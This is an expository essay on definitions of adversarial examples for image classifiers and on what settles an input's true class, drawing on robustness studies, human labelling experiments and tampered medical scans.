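One way to define the true class of an uncertain input is to use probabilities. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, call x′ an adversarial example for an original x with label y if

h(x′) ≠ y and p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other label y′

Here p(y | x′) is the probability that an input identical to x′ has label y, under the process that produces the data. The original label must remain the most probable one after the change. This is a version of the same-class assumption, stated as a condition that each altered input must meet.

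Stutz and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes, in which every input of class 1 is the number 0 and every input of class −1 is the number ε. A boundary between 0 and ε classifies every input correctly. An attacker who may change an input by ε can move 0 to ε, and the classifier then answers −1. The corrupted-instance definition counts this answer as an error, which seems to imply that no accurate classifier can be robust. But an input at ε has label −1 with probability 1. The original label is no longer the most probable one, so the moved input is not an adversarial example.

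Stutz and colleagues use the same reasoning against an argument by Tsipras and colleagues that on some tasks no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In a simplified version of that argument, each input consists of two numbers, and its label is 1 or −1. The first number matches the label in 90% of cases. The second averages 3 for label 1 and −3 for label −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker may change an input by up to 6, which is enough to move the second number from 3 to −3. Stutz and colleagues reply that −1 is the more probable label for the changed input, so a classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake. They acknowledge that this reply depends on accepting their definition.

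Stutz and colleagues' definition doesn't cover inputs that never occur, because those inputs have no label probabilities. In the case with inputs only at 0 and ε, the number ε/2 has no most probable label. They restrict their examples to inputs that can occur and leave a more general definition for later work.

Their own experiments show that the gap is wide. They built a dataset by randomly moving, rotating and distorting the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, so they knew exactly which images the process could produce. They then altered letters in the usual way and looked for the nearest image that the process could have produced with the same font and letter. This was almost always the original, so the altered letters were outside the set of possible images and had zero probability. The altered panda is presumably outside the set of possible photographs in the same sense, so a definition limited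 to inputs that can occur would exclude the best-known adversarial example.

The definition is better suited to another kind of altered image that Stutz and colleagues made. They changed the settings of a program that generates characters, so that the result was still a character, such as an 8 without its tail. They trained a separate generator for each class so that the altered character would stay in its class. When they used a single generator for all the classes, some of the altered characters became other characters and no longer met the definition. Stutz and colleagues consider the images that do meet it ordinary classification errors, because such images could have occurred anyway.

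### A ground truth for inputs that never occur

Petersen and Zech's textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2025) avoids the gap by assuming a ground-truth function g that gives an answer for every possible input. In their example, g(x) is 1 for a panda, −1 for a wombat and 0 for an input irrelevant to the task, such as pure noise. They interpret g as how a person would classify the image, so a slightly altered photograph of a panda still has g = 1 even though no camera would produce it.

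An input x′ is an adversarial example to x if it is within the perturbation limit and meets two further conditions:

g(x)·g(x′) > 0

h(x) = g(x) and h(x′) ≠ g(x′)

The product in the first line is positive only if both inputs are pandas or both are wombats. It is −1 if someone turns the panda into a wombat, and 0 if they add so much noise that nobody can recognise it, so neither result is an adversarial example under this definition. Fenaux and Kerschbaum use a similar label, ⊥, but do not require the true class to stay the same.

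The second line requires the classifier to be right about the original and wrong about the altered input. On the number line with a learned boundary of 0.1, only originals between 0.1 and 0.15 meet this requirement, which is 2.5% of inputs. If the learned boundary is 0, no originals meet it.

As Petersen and Zech point out, a classifier that is wrong about every input has no adversarial examples, because the original must be correctly classified. A low number of adversarial examples is therefore a good sign only if the classifier is also accurate.

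Their definition also shows what "perfect" has to mean when a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. They describe a classifier that makes no mistakes on any input that can occur and yet can be fooled. Here is a version with invented numbers. Each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the true class depends only on whether x₁ is above or below 0. In all the data, x₂ happens to be 0. The classifier uses the score

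0.1·x₁ + x₂

The second term is always 0 on the data, so the score always has the right sign. The input (0.5, 0) scores 0.05. If an attacker changes it to (0.5, −0.06), the score becomes −0.01 and the classifier's answer is wrong, because x₁ is still 0.5 and so the true class has not changed. Testing on more data from the same source would not reveal the fault, because x₂ would be 0 in all of it.

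Petersen and Zech prove that, for linear rules like this one, a correctly classified input has an adversarial example if it is closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true boundary. Here the classifier's boundary is about 0.05 away and the true boundary is 0.5 away.

### Which of two neighbours is the adversarial one

Petersen and Zech require the classifier to be right about the original, so whether an input counts as adversarial depends on which input is taken as the original. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) consider a misclassified original with a correctly classified neighbour, and ask whether the original should then count as adversarial relative to that neighbour.

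On the number line with the learned boundary at 0.1, the inputs 0.08 and 0.12 are both positive and 0.04 apart. The classifier gets 0.12 right and 0.08 wrong. Under the prediction-change definition, each is an adversarial example for the other, so the correctly classified 0.12 counts as one if the attacker starts from 0.08. Under the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions, only 0.08 counts, because the classifier gets it wrong.

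Mu and Lim's definition requires the classifier to be right about the original and wrong about a neighbour, judged by the original's label. If the test set contains 0.12, then 0.08 is an adversarial example to it, but if the test set contains 0.08 instead, the same input is an ordinary test error and has no adversarial examples. Mu and Lim note this ambiguity but keep the definition, which they consider the most intuitive and widely accepted one.

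The choice of original also affects reported figures. Researchers often calculate an attack's success rate only on originals that the classifier gets right, as Stutz and colleagues do. In the example, three different figures correctly describe the same classifier. An attacker can spoil 2.5% of all inputs, which is about 2.6% of the inputs that the classifier gets right. Adding the 5% that it gets wrong without an attack gives 7.5%.

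Measuring error under any of them is harder for a real network, because the definitions only require that a suitable neighbour exists. Mu and Lim estimate that even an MNIST image can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours within a limit, which is too many to check. Researchers instead run an attack for a limited number of steps, which can miss errors that exist. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true accuracy, and it depends on the attack they chose.

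### Evans's objections and the research game

In his 2018 talk, Evans listed three problems with defining adversarial examples by distance:

1. Every model with boundaries has adversarial examples.
2. The limit on the attacker's strength is very unnatural.
3. The definition values all adversarial examples equally.

The perfect classifier on the number line shows the problem with boundaries, since inputs on either side of 0 count as attacks on each other. Evans added that two-dimensional drawings are misleading because they show only a few inputs near a boundary, whereas in thousands of dimensions every input is near a boundary and near every class.

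This objection does not rule out every distance definition. The error-region definition also limits distance, yet it gives the perfect classifier no adversarial examples. The simpler definitions also work if no two inputs of different classes are within 2ε of each other, because a classifier can then, in principle, place its boundaries more than ε away from all of them. So the objection applies when ε is too large for an original's label to carry over to every input within that distance, or when the definition allows inputs that never occur to serve as originals.

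The objection about the attacker's strength is harder to answer. Evans and his colleagues built a detector for altered images that compares a classifier's answers before and after simplifying the image, for example by reducing the number of shades. Simplifying the image often removes a small change, so a large difference between the answers suggests an attack. On MNIST, the detector caught 98.2% of the altered images from one set of attacks and raised false alarms on fewer than 4% of ordinary ones. When the attacker knew about the detector and accepted any wrong class, the attack succeeded in 6% of cases within a typical limit on the size of the change, and in 68% without a limit. Someone who saw only the 6% figure would think the detector much safer than it is.

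Evans's data also show how much the effort of finding an adversarial example can vary between photographs, which a count of the photographs that have one does not measure. One attack could only submit images to a classifier and read its scores. It needed an average of 60,378 submissions per CIFAR-10 photograph, but only 15,795 for the 20 photographs that needed the fewest. For an attacker who needs any 20 successes, choosing photographs at random took 3.86 times as many submissions as it would if the attacker knew those 20 in advance. A simple method of predicting which photographs would need the fewest submissions reduced this to 1.3 times.

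Goodfellow had spoken at the same workshop earlier that day, and his view of distance limits answers part of the criticism. He treats them only as the rules of a research game, so he can accept that they are unnatural for a real attacker. The problem with boundaries does not arise if researchers choose ε so that the true class stays the same. He also shares Evans's concern about treating all errors alike. If two classifiers make the same number of mistakes, he prefers the one whose mistakes are less useful to an attacker.

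Goodfellow's defence of the game depends on whether researchers can learn anything from it about inputs outside the limit. He had hoped that some simple method would win the game and also do well on inputs that are hard to label, but by 2018 none had. The most successful methods trained the classifier directly on the quantity the game measures, and their success did not extend beyond the limit. The MNIST classifier that had best withstood attacks under an L∞ limit failed when researchers switched to L1. Goodfellow called the outcome disappointing and recommended that researchers also study other kinds of attack.

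## Whether a small change leaves the true class alone

Researchers who give every image within ε of an original the same label as the original rely on the same-class assumption. Goodfellow's distances show only that, for the MNIST digits he compared, this never gives one image two different labels when ε is 0.3. An image could still be close to a 3, far from every other digit in the dataset, and look like a 5. Checking whether this happens requires people to label the altered images.

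### When the class changes and the answer doesn't

Most attacks look for a change that people ignore and a classifier doesn't. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for the reverse, a change that people notice and the classifier ignores. They called the results invariance-based adversarial examples. If h is the classifier and c gives the true class, such an example x′ made from an original x satisfies

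h(x′) = h(x) and c(x′) ≠ c(x)

If the classifier was right about x, it is wrong about x′, because it gives both inputs the same answer although they belong to different classes.

To find such inputs, Jacobsen and colleagues built a neural network that can run backwards because it keeps the information an ordinary network discards between the pixels and the class scores. It turns an ImageNet photograph into 1,000 class scores and a long list of leftover numbers, and classifies by the scores alone. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the leftover numbers from another and ran the network backwards to get a picture. The picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate as two standard networks, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% compared with their 28.7% and 30.4%.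 The researchers also got nearly the same effect on an ordinary network by adjusting pixels step by step.

These changes had no size limit, and without one the idea has little content, because ordinary errors also meet the condition. Suppose a classifier misreads an unaltered 8 as a 3. Compared with any correctly classified 3, that 8 belongs to another class but gets the same answer. Jacobsen and colleagues accept this and point out that without a limit, the same input can be an invariance-based example relative to one original and an adversarial example of the usual kind relative to another. With a limit, the question is whether the true class can change within the range where researchers assume it can't.

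### Turning one digit into another

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) adds a limit on the size of the perturbation and a requirement that the altered image still belong to some class, which excludes a digit blurred until it is unreadable. In one of the paper's pictures, changing 20 of the 784 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

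Their attack does not use a classifier. It starts from a test digit, say an 8, slightly rotates, shifts and resizes each training digit from the other classes, and picks the one that most resembles the 8. Suppose this is a 3. One version of the attack limits the number of changed pixels (L0). It sorts the differences between the two images into connected groups and copies over only the groups needed to make a plausible 3. Successful examples had about 26 changed pixels on average. The other version limits the change to each pixel (L∞) and moves every pixel towards its value in the 3 as far as the limit allows.

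An L∞ limit of 0.4 is large for images that are almost entirely black and white. A pixel in a stroke can fade from 1 to 0.6 and a background pixel can rise from 0 to 0.4, so the old strokes and the new ones end up almost equally bright. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit, until each looked to that researcher like a different digit.

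Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified MNIST digits for comparison and half altered. Everybody gave the same label to 98 of 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label other than the original.

| Alteration | Digits that people read as a different digit |
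|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels (L0), automatic | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automatic | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automatic | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

Some of these figures are uncertain. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report on the same study, gives the same 55% and 21% in its table, but its text reports that people agreed on a new label for only 48 and 14 of the 100 images. The 2020 text's counts of 55 changed labels, 34 unchanged and 18 without agreement add up to 107, whereas the 2019 counts of 48, 34 and 18 add up to 100. Perhaps the higher figures include every image for which a new label was the most common answer, even without agreement.

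Even by the lower figures, the same-class assumption fails for MNIST at a limit of 0.3, which researchers often use. For at least one digit in seven, some image within the limit looks like a different digit to most people. At 0.3, working by hand succeeded only slightly more often than the automatic attack, which suggests that not many more digits can be changed within that limit. At 0.4, working by hand succeeded more than twice as often as the automatic attack, and the assumption fails for nearly every digit.

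### Why the score counts the error as a success

In 2019, Zhang and others published a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of the test digits, they could prove that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel would alter the classifier's correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their 100 automatically altered digits, which were changed within that limit. It gave the original label for 96 of them, so a standard test would score it at 96%. But people now read 37 of the digits differently, and the classifier agreed with people on only 63 of the 100. It apparently got the digits that people still read the same way right and nearly all the others wrong. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

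The proof is correct, as Tramèr and colleagues say, and it guarantees that the answer will stay the same. Whether the answer should stay the same depends on the same-class assumption, which the proof doesn't address. The standard score compares the answer with the original's label (the corrupted-instance definition), so when a change has turned a 3 into a 5, "3" counts as correct and "5" as wrong.

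A classifier can learn to ignore a change of class and still do well on ordinary digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a model that, in simplified form, has two numbers per input. The first number is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true class. The second is 1 or −1, and its sign nearly always matches the first in the data that researchers collected, though not in the world at large. Suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 0.6. The attacker can then move the first number from 0.5 to −0.1, which changes the true class. A classifier that uses the first number is still right, but its standard score falls to 0%. A classifier that uses only the second number ignores what defines the class, but it still scores close to 100% because the attacker can't change that number's sign, since 1 falls no lower than 0.4.

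MNIST contains such features. For example, the number of bright pixels in an image should have little to do with whether it shows an 8, but in this dataset of neatly centred digits it predicts this fairly well, and changes of 0.4 per pixel don't affect it much. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the classifiers agree with people more often, but those trained to withstand large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

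Tramèr and colleagues go further and argue that training for robustness actively makes classifiers worse at noticing real changes of class. They compared several on the digits that people had relabelled:

| Classifier | Agrees with people, 0.3 limit | Agrees with people, 0.4 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% |
| Trained to withstand changes of 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, another robust classifier | 0% | 8% |

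The column for 0.3 covers only about 20 images, and the comparison depends heavily on the choice of undefended classifier. In the 2019 report by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended classifier also scored 0% at this limit, and on the digits with few changed pixels it agreed with people 54% of the time, slightly less than two of the defended ones. In the 2020 paper, the undefended classifier scored 80% on those digits. Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence from a series of classifiers they trained in the same way, varying only the limit. The larger the change a classifier was trained to withstand, the less often it agreed with people about the relabelled digits.

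Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that perfectly matches human perception is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned with the true classes if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another. With such a distance, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every input correctly, because the nearest example would always have the right label. A test can safely reuse an original's label without such a distance, as long as no input within ε of the original belongs to another class. A small enough ε ensures this, but the test then leaves out many larger changes that people would also ignore.

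A small L2 change can alter the true class of an ordinary photograph. In one example, the researchers replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere within that distance must call the pineapple a goldfinch, but one that doesn't may be fooled by a change nobody can see. Covering up the object in a photograph is a small change by this measure whenever the object is small.

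### The highest attainable score on attacked photographs

Tramèr and colleagues altered their digits to change what people saw. Ordinary attacks are designed only to fool the classifier, so they might never produce an image whose true class has changed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this on the field's most closely watched benchmark. In that benchmark, AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, can change every colour value in the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs by up to 8/255. A classifier scores a point for each photograph it still gives the original label.

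Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trained a network that scored a record 73.71% on attacked photographs, getting 2,629 of them wrong. Three members of the team labelled all 2,629 at their own pace over several days, choosing one of ten classes for each and marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 did the same task. The three people then labelled the same photographs without the attack, for comparison.

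On average, people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked photographs than on the clean ones, and everyone's fell by at least 21%. The attack did not target people, and they could take as long as they liked. GPT-4 named the original class for 44% of the attacked photographs.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked photograph valid if two of the four labellers, or one with high confidence, still gave the original label. Of the 2,629 photographs, 727 were invalid. In about 280 of these (39%), most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network. The researchers describe features of birds, deer or dogs in these pictures that the originals plainly lack. The other 440 or so were ambiguous, and the labellers could not clearly name anything in them.

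Both groups lower the score, but for different reasons. If a photograph of a cat now looks like a bird to most people and the network answers "bird", the benchmark records an error even though the network agrees with people. On the altered digits, the scoring error was the reverse, and a classifier got credit for disagreeing with people. An ambiguous photograph has lost its old class without gaining a new one, so none of the ten answers is clearly right.

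The paper estimates how well people would do on the whole benchmark by crediting the average person with all 7,371 photographs that the network got right:

| | All photographs | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

A network that classified every input as people do would therefore score about 90%, so the best network, at 73.71%, is closer to matching people than a comparison with 100% would suggest. The 90% is an upper bound, because nobody labelled the 7,371 inputs the network got right. People may also see some of those as a different class, in which case they are invariance-based examples that were scored as correct.

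The 90% figure is less reliable than its two decimal places suggest. All three labellers were on the team. The paper attributes the missing 10% to the attack, but its averages imply that a person also misread more than a tenth of the same photographs in their clean versions, so the attack cannot account for all of the 727. The photographs are only 32 pixels square, and some were hard to recognise even before the attack.

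The paper has a second argument for the same figure. The researchers trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to their results under attack, and extended it to unlimited size and perfect data. The curve levels off near 90%, and they take the match with human performance as a sign that the ceiling is real. But this is a long extrapolation from networks that reach 74% at most. Another curve fitted in the same paper has a slightly higher minimum loss (0.52 instead of 0.48) and would level off at about 87%, by the paper's own conversion from loss to accuracy. Even on the more favourable curve, reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024.

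The labelling experiment by Bartoldson and colleagues supports the claim that a classifier that labels images as people do cannot get a perfect score. Their conclusion that a perfect score is impossible is broader than that. The digit classifier with the guarantee shows that training can produce classifiers that keep giving an image its original label after people no longer would. If a CIFAR-10 network ever scored well above 90%, it might have learned to do the same, and only having people label its attacked photographs could rule that out.

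So far the question has not come up. The 73.71% from 2024 was still the best result in April 2026 on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this benchmark. MeanSparse, a variant of the same network, scored 75.28% under the standard attacks, but a further attack lowered that to 73.10%. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the photographs that attacks can make invalid. But the attacks produce different images for each network, so a list drawn up for one network may not fit another.

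### Guessing, hesitating and seeing something else

Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have also shown people adversarial images to learn about human vision. Reports of this work often say that the images "fool humans", which can mean at least three things: people can guess what a machine will answer, their own answers shift somewhat towards the machine's, or they see a different object. If human judgement sets the true class, only the third result means that the true class has changed.

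*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes experiments in which Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people nonsense images that networks confidently assign to some class. They asked which label a computer was most likely to have given, and for most of the images people chose correctly more often than chance. According to Buckner, they explain this by saying that networks capture how similar things look to people but cannot distinguish what something looks like from what it is.

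The finding does not make the network's answer right. Someone may guess that a computer would call a pattern of yellow and black stripes a school bus, yet be sure that it is a pattern of stripes. The question was about the computer, so a correct guess is no evidence that the person saw a bus. It is also easy to do better than chance. With two labels to choose from, random guesses are right half the time, and noticing that the image is yellow may be enough to rule out "submarine". Such guesses do count against the idea that the network's answers are wholly arbitrary, but those answers can still be wrong.

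In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues asked people about the image itself and gave them little time to look. In the example that Buckner reproduces, people often classified a slightly altered photograph of a cat as a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues note that images of this kind, made by attacking networks without special training for robustness, mislead people only when their time is limited. Given longer, people name the original object, so the true class has not changed by any standard that gives them enough time to look. Whether a hurried judgement should count instead is part of the question of which human judgement sets the standard.

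A small change to an image can shift people's choices without changing the image's true class. Suppose that 95 of 100 people call a photograph a cat and five call it a dog, and that after an imperceptible change 88 call it a cat and 12 a dog. With enough people, an experimenter could show that the change caused the shift. The photograph is still a cat under Meng's definition, which uses people's prevailing judgement, so a network that answers "dog" is still wrong. Physiological evidence calls for the same caution. Guo and colleagues reported in 2022 that attacks can alter the responses of individual neurons in primates, but a neuron's response does not by itself show what the animal sees.

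The clearest evidence that people can see a different object comes from attacks on networks trained to be robust. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that small L2 changes to ImageNet photographs can mislead people, and do so more easily when the attacked network has been made robust. In such cases people may fail to work out the original class even with extra time. Veerabadran and colleagues also reported in 2023 that adversarial images affect people. The relabelled photographs in Bartoldson and colleagues' own study and the altered digits are also evidence of this kind. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Sharif and others found in 2018 that changes of 25/255, three times the benchmark's limit, reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 photographs.

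A plausible reason why robust networks matter is that they have learned to ignore most of the faint patterns that mean nothing to people. An undefended network reacts to those patterns, so an attack can exploit them without touching anything a person would look at. To change a robust network's answer within the limit, an attack has to alter edges, textures and colours that people use too. Similarly, some of the images that Salvatore and colleagues grew from noise looked like horses or dogs to people, but only when they used a highly robust network.

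When an attack misleads an undefended network, people still recover the original class once they have time to look. Attacks on the most robust networks sometimes mislead people too. Of the 2,629 attacked photographs that misled the best network on the leaderboard, about 280, or roughly one in nine, misled most of the people in the same way. Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that human vision remains far more robust than any network, or at least that the changes which mislead networks don't mislead people. That is a fair summary for undefended networks but too strong for the most robust ones. The limit of 8/255 allows images that people see as something else whichever network is under attack, but an attack can usually mislead a weak network without having to produce anything close to one.

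## What settles the true class of an input

Tramèr and colleagues counted an altered 3 as a 5 because most people read it as a 5. Xu and colleagues counted an altered PDF file as malicious because it still did harm when they ran it. No dataset had a label for either input, so both groups had to determine its true class themselves. Human judgment settled the class of the digit but could not have settled that of the PDF file, which would have been malicious even if people had looked at it and called it harmless.

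### Four standards

Researchers settle the true class of an input in at least four ways:

| Standard | What settles the class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent fact | A test that doesn't depend on how the input looks | A biopsy, or running a program |
| Cause | Whatever produced the input | The animal that stood before the camera |
| Human judgement | What people answer when they examine the input | Most readers take a digit for a 4 |
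| Reference label or designer's rule | What a dataset records, or what its makers decided to count | Toy guns count as guns |

The standards agree for most photographs, but they disagree about one photograph of a snake in ImageNet. It was labeled "Saharan horned viper", and to anyone but an expert the animal looks almost exactly like a sidewinder, a rattlesnake of the American deserts. Volkov and colleagues used a reverse image search to trace the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah, and changed the label to "sidewinder". The biologist's location is strong evidence of which species was photographed, though not proof, because the biologist could have taken the photograph elsewhere. A layperson could not have determined the species from the pixels alone.

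People can agree that an object is a plastic toy gun and still disagree about whether it belongs in a class of guns, so somebody has to make a rule. Volkov and colleagues label a toy as the class it imitates and mark it as a "rendition". Similarly, they label a television that appears only in a barbershop mirror as a television and mark it as a "reflection". Another team could choose different rules without making a mistake, but a classifier will lose points if it follows different rules from the team that labeled the images.

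### Malware, photographs and the Trojan horse

In his 2018 talk, Evans compared three deceptions. For each he separated the classifier's answer from what he called "reality", with the quotation marks:

| Case | Classifier's answer | "Reality" |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan horse | The Trojans judge it a gift | Physical reality: an invading army |
| Malware | The detector answers "benign" | What the file does on the victim's computer |
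| Photograph | The network gives one class | Human perception gives another |

In the case of the Trojan horse, people are the classifier, and they are wrong even though the prevailing judgement in the city was that the horse was a gift. Evans quotes the passage of the *Aeneid* in which Laocoön warns the crowd that Greeks may be hiding in the wood. Laocoön would have been right even if every other Trojan had disagreed with him.

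For photographs, Evans treats human perception as the reality to check the network against, rather than as something to be checked. This is convenient, because someone who has only an image file can't look inside it, as one could with the horse, or run it, as one can with a program. But many photographs show a real thing that already has a class. The snake, for example, was one species or the other before anybody looked at its picture. Using perception as the standard makes the class depend on what the picture looks like rather than on what it is a picture of.

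### Prevailing judgement or an absolute standard

Under Meng's formal definition, people's prevailing judgement is the standard for every task, so *MagNet* describes an imperfect classifier as one "unable to match human decisions". By this standard, a classifier that did better than people would also be imperfect.

There is a good argument for letting human judgment settle the true class. Many classes exist only because people sort things that way. A handwritten 4 is a mark that readers take for a 4. If every reader took a certain mark for a 9, no measurement of the ink could show that they were all mistaken. The writer might object, but a mark that only its writer can read as a 4 is a poor example of one. Researchers can also ask people what they think, whereas there may be no way to consult an absolute standard.

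Goodfellow treats human labels only as an approximation to the truth. He points out that people are not very good at recognising some of ImageNet's obscure classes, such as the dhole, an Asian wild dog. He would like a machine that is harder to fool than a human. Under Meng's definition, such a machine would be wrong whenever it saw through an illusion that fooled most people.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, including Goodfellow, support his position with an example about prime numbers in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). Suppose a model has to decide whether 91 is prime. Many people in a hurry would say yes, but 91 is 7 × 13, and we want the model to give the correct answer even if the wrong one is more popular. They also point out that if an adversarial example were defined as an input on which a model departs from human judgement, nobody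 could ever make one for a human.

In their experiment with hurried viewers, the researchers tried to make adversarial examples that fool people. The 38 participants saw each photograph for about a sixteenth of a second and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbation misled them less often when the researchers turned it upside down before adding it, so its effect did not come only from making the photographs harder to see. In another test, neither choice was right. For example, participants saw an aeroplane and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". More than half the time, they chose the class that the attack favoured.

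Elsayed and colleagues judged these people wrong by the unaltered photograph's label, which they kept because people with unlimited time generally still agree with it. In practice, they were comparing hurried human judgement with unhurried judgement. They acknowledge that anyone who wants to fool people with unlimited time will need a better source of truth than human labels. The prime number example shows that truth and popular opinion can differ, but it doesn't provide an absolute standard for photographs.

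People can be shown to be wrong, which is a problem for Meng's view. One could choose better judges, such as snake experts who have plenty of time and can trace the source of the photograph, but the only reason to prefer them to passers-by is that they are more likely to be right about the snake, which concedes Goodfellow's point. Annotators also act as if there is a right answer. Volkov and colleagues describe an earlier study in which annotators reviewed difficult images where the language model GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs. In about half the cases, the annotators admitted they had been wrong or added the model's answer to their own.

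Goodfellow's view is hardest to apply to images whose class no outside fact determines. When an attack turns a 3 into something that looks like a 5, nobody wrote or intended a 5, so it is hard to say what settles the image's class if its readers do not. Elsayed and colleagues call it "philosophically difficult" to define the class of an image that does not picture a real object, and artificial images raise further doubts about whether a network's answer to them is a mistake. An absolute standard also does not help with the toy gun, because the disagreement there is about the rule.

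So neither view works for every class. Goodfellow's view works better where something outside the image can show that most people are wrong, as with snakes, viruses and prime numbers. Meng's suits classes that depend on how people read a mark.

### Scans with tumours added or removed

Tampered medical scans are a harder test of the two views, because the judges are experts and the fact in question is about a patient's body. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) used mammograms of 1,284 women. Biopsies had confirmed breast cancer in 366 of them, and the other 918 had negative findings that still held after at least a year.

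The researchers trained a program to separate mammograms with cancer from the rest. They also trained two image generators, one that inserted cancerous-looking tissue into a mammogram and one that removed it. They then altered every image in the test set:

| Patient's true condition | Program right on the real image | Of these, program wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer (tissue removed from image) | 44 of 74 | 42 of 44 |
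| No cancer (tissue inserted) | 319 of 364 | 209 of 319 |

Together, the changes reversed 251 of 363 correct answers, or 69.1%. Before any changes, the program had missed the cancer in 30 of the 74 images from cancer patients. Judging answers by biopsy is strict, because a miss counts as an error even when the cancer hardly shows in the image.

Five breast-imaging radiologists looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and each recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes. They then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images side by side and judged a new set. Two recognised clearly more fakes than before, one recognised fewer (27% instead of 44%), and two stayed about the same. Two of the five also became worse at recognising real images. The radiologists only had to say whether an image was genuine, so the study doesn't show how often they would have given a wrong diagnosis. Recognising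 a fake also doesn't reveal whether the woman has cancer.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) asked for diagnoses from three-dimensional CT scans of the lungs. Their software cuts a small cube out of a scan, blanks its centre and fills the gap with tissue that fits the surroundings. It then adds noise to match the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back. One version of the software was trained on scans with tumours and the other on healthy tissue.

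Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years' experience, diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that anybody had tampered with them. A program that had won a million-dollar competition for diagnosing lung cancer did the same task. The table gives the number of patients each diagnosed wrongly:

| Scans | Number | Radiologists | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, no cancer | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
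| Unaltered, cancer | 10 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Cancer added | 30 | 29, 30, 30 | 30 |
| Cancer removed | 30 | 28, 27, 26 | 26 |

By these counts, the radiologists were wrong in 99% of their readings of scans with added cancer and in 90% of their readings of scans with cancer removed. Elsewhere the paper gives higher figures for removal, 94% for the radiologists and 100% for the program. The radiologists agreed that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

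Mirsky and colleagues then told the three radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancers and 87% of those with cancers removed, though with five scans of each kind, that is only 9 and 13 of 15 readings. Cruder fakes were easier to detect. When the researchers pasted tumours from other scans into ten healthy ones, one of the radiologists identified all ten but also mistook three real tumours for fakes.

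Letting the prevailing judgement of qualified people settle the true class would have very odd consequences here. In 89 of 90 readings, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in patients whose tumours a computer had drawn. By that standard, the radiologists and the program that agreed with them were right, and the attack on the program had failed.

The study's ground truth depends partly on expert judgement. Mirsky and colleagues took the positions of the real tumours from notes that other radiologists had made on the unaltered scans, rather than from biopsies. They didn't need such judgement for the added tumours, which they knew were false because they had put them there.

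### The patient or the picture

Someone could still argue that the radiologists in the mammogram study read the scans correctly, because the scans did show tumours even though the patients had none. Whether the radiologists were wrong depends on whether the true class belongs to the scan or the patient.

Zhou and colleagues measured their program by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the real mammograms, the AUC was 0.82. For the altered ones, the researchers switched the labels, so that an image with inserted cancer counted as positive and one with its cancer removed counted as negative. With these labels, the AUC was 0.94. The program did better on the altered images, judged by what they showed, than on the real ones, perhaps because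 the inserted tissue was more typical than many real tumours.

If the labels had stayed with the patients instead, every positive would become a negative and vice versa. The same program, images and scores would then give an AUC of 1 − 0.94 = 0.06, far worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues read the 0.94 as a sign that the program was largely fooled, which makes sense only if the patient's condition ultimately determines the true class.

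The error-region definition uses the true class of the altered input, c(x′), so it also depends on whether that class describes the picture or the patient. Suppose an attacker inserts a tumour into a healthy patient's scan. If the class describes the picture, it changes to "cancer", so the answer "cancer" is correct and the altered scan is not an adversarial example. If the class describes the patient, it stays "healthy" however much the file changes, even if the attacker replaces the whole scan with a stranger's.

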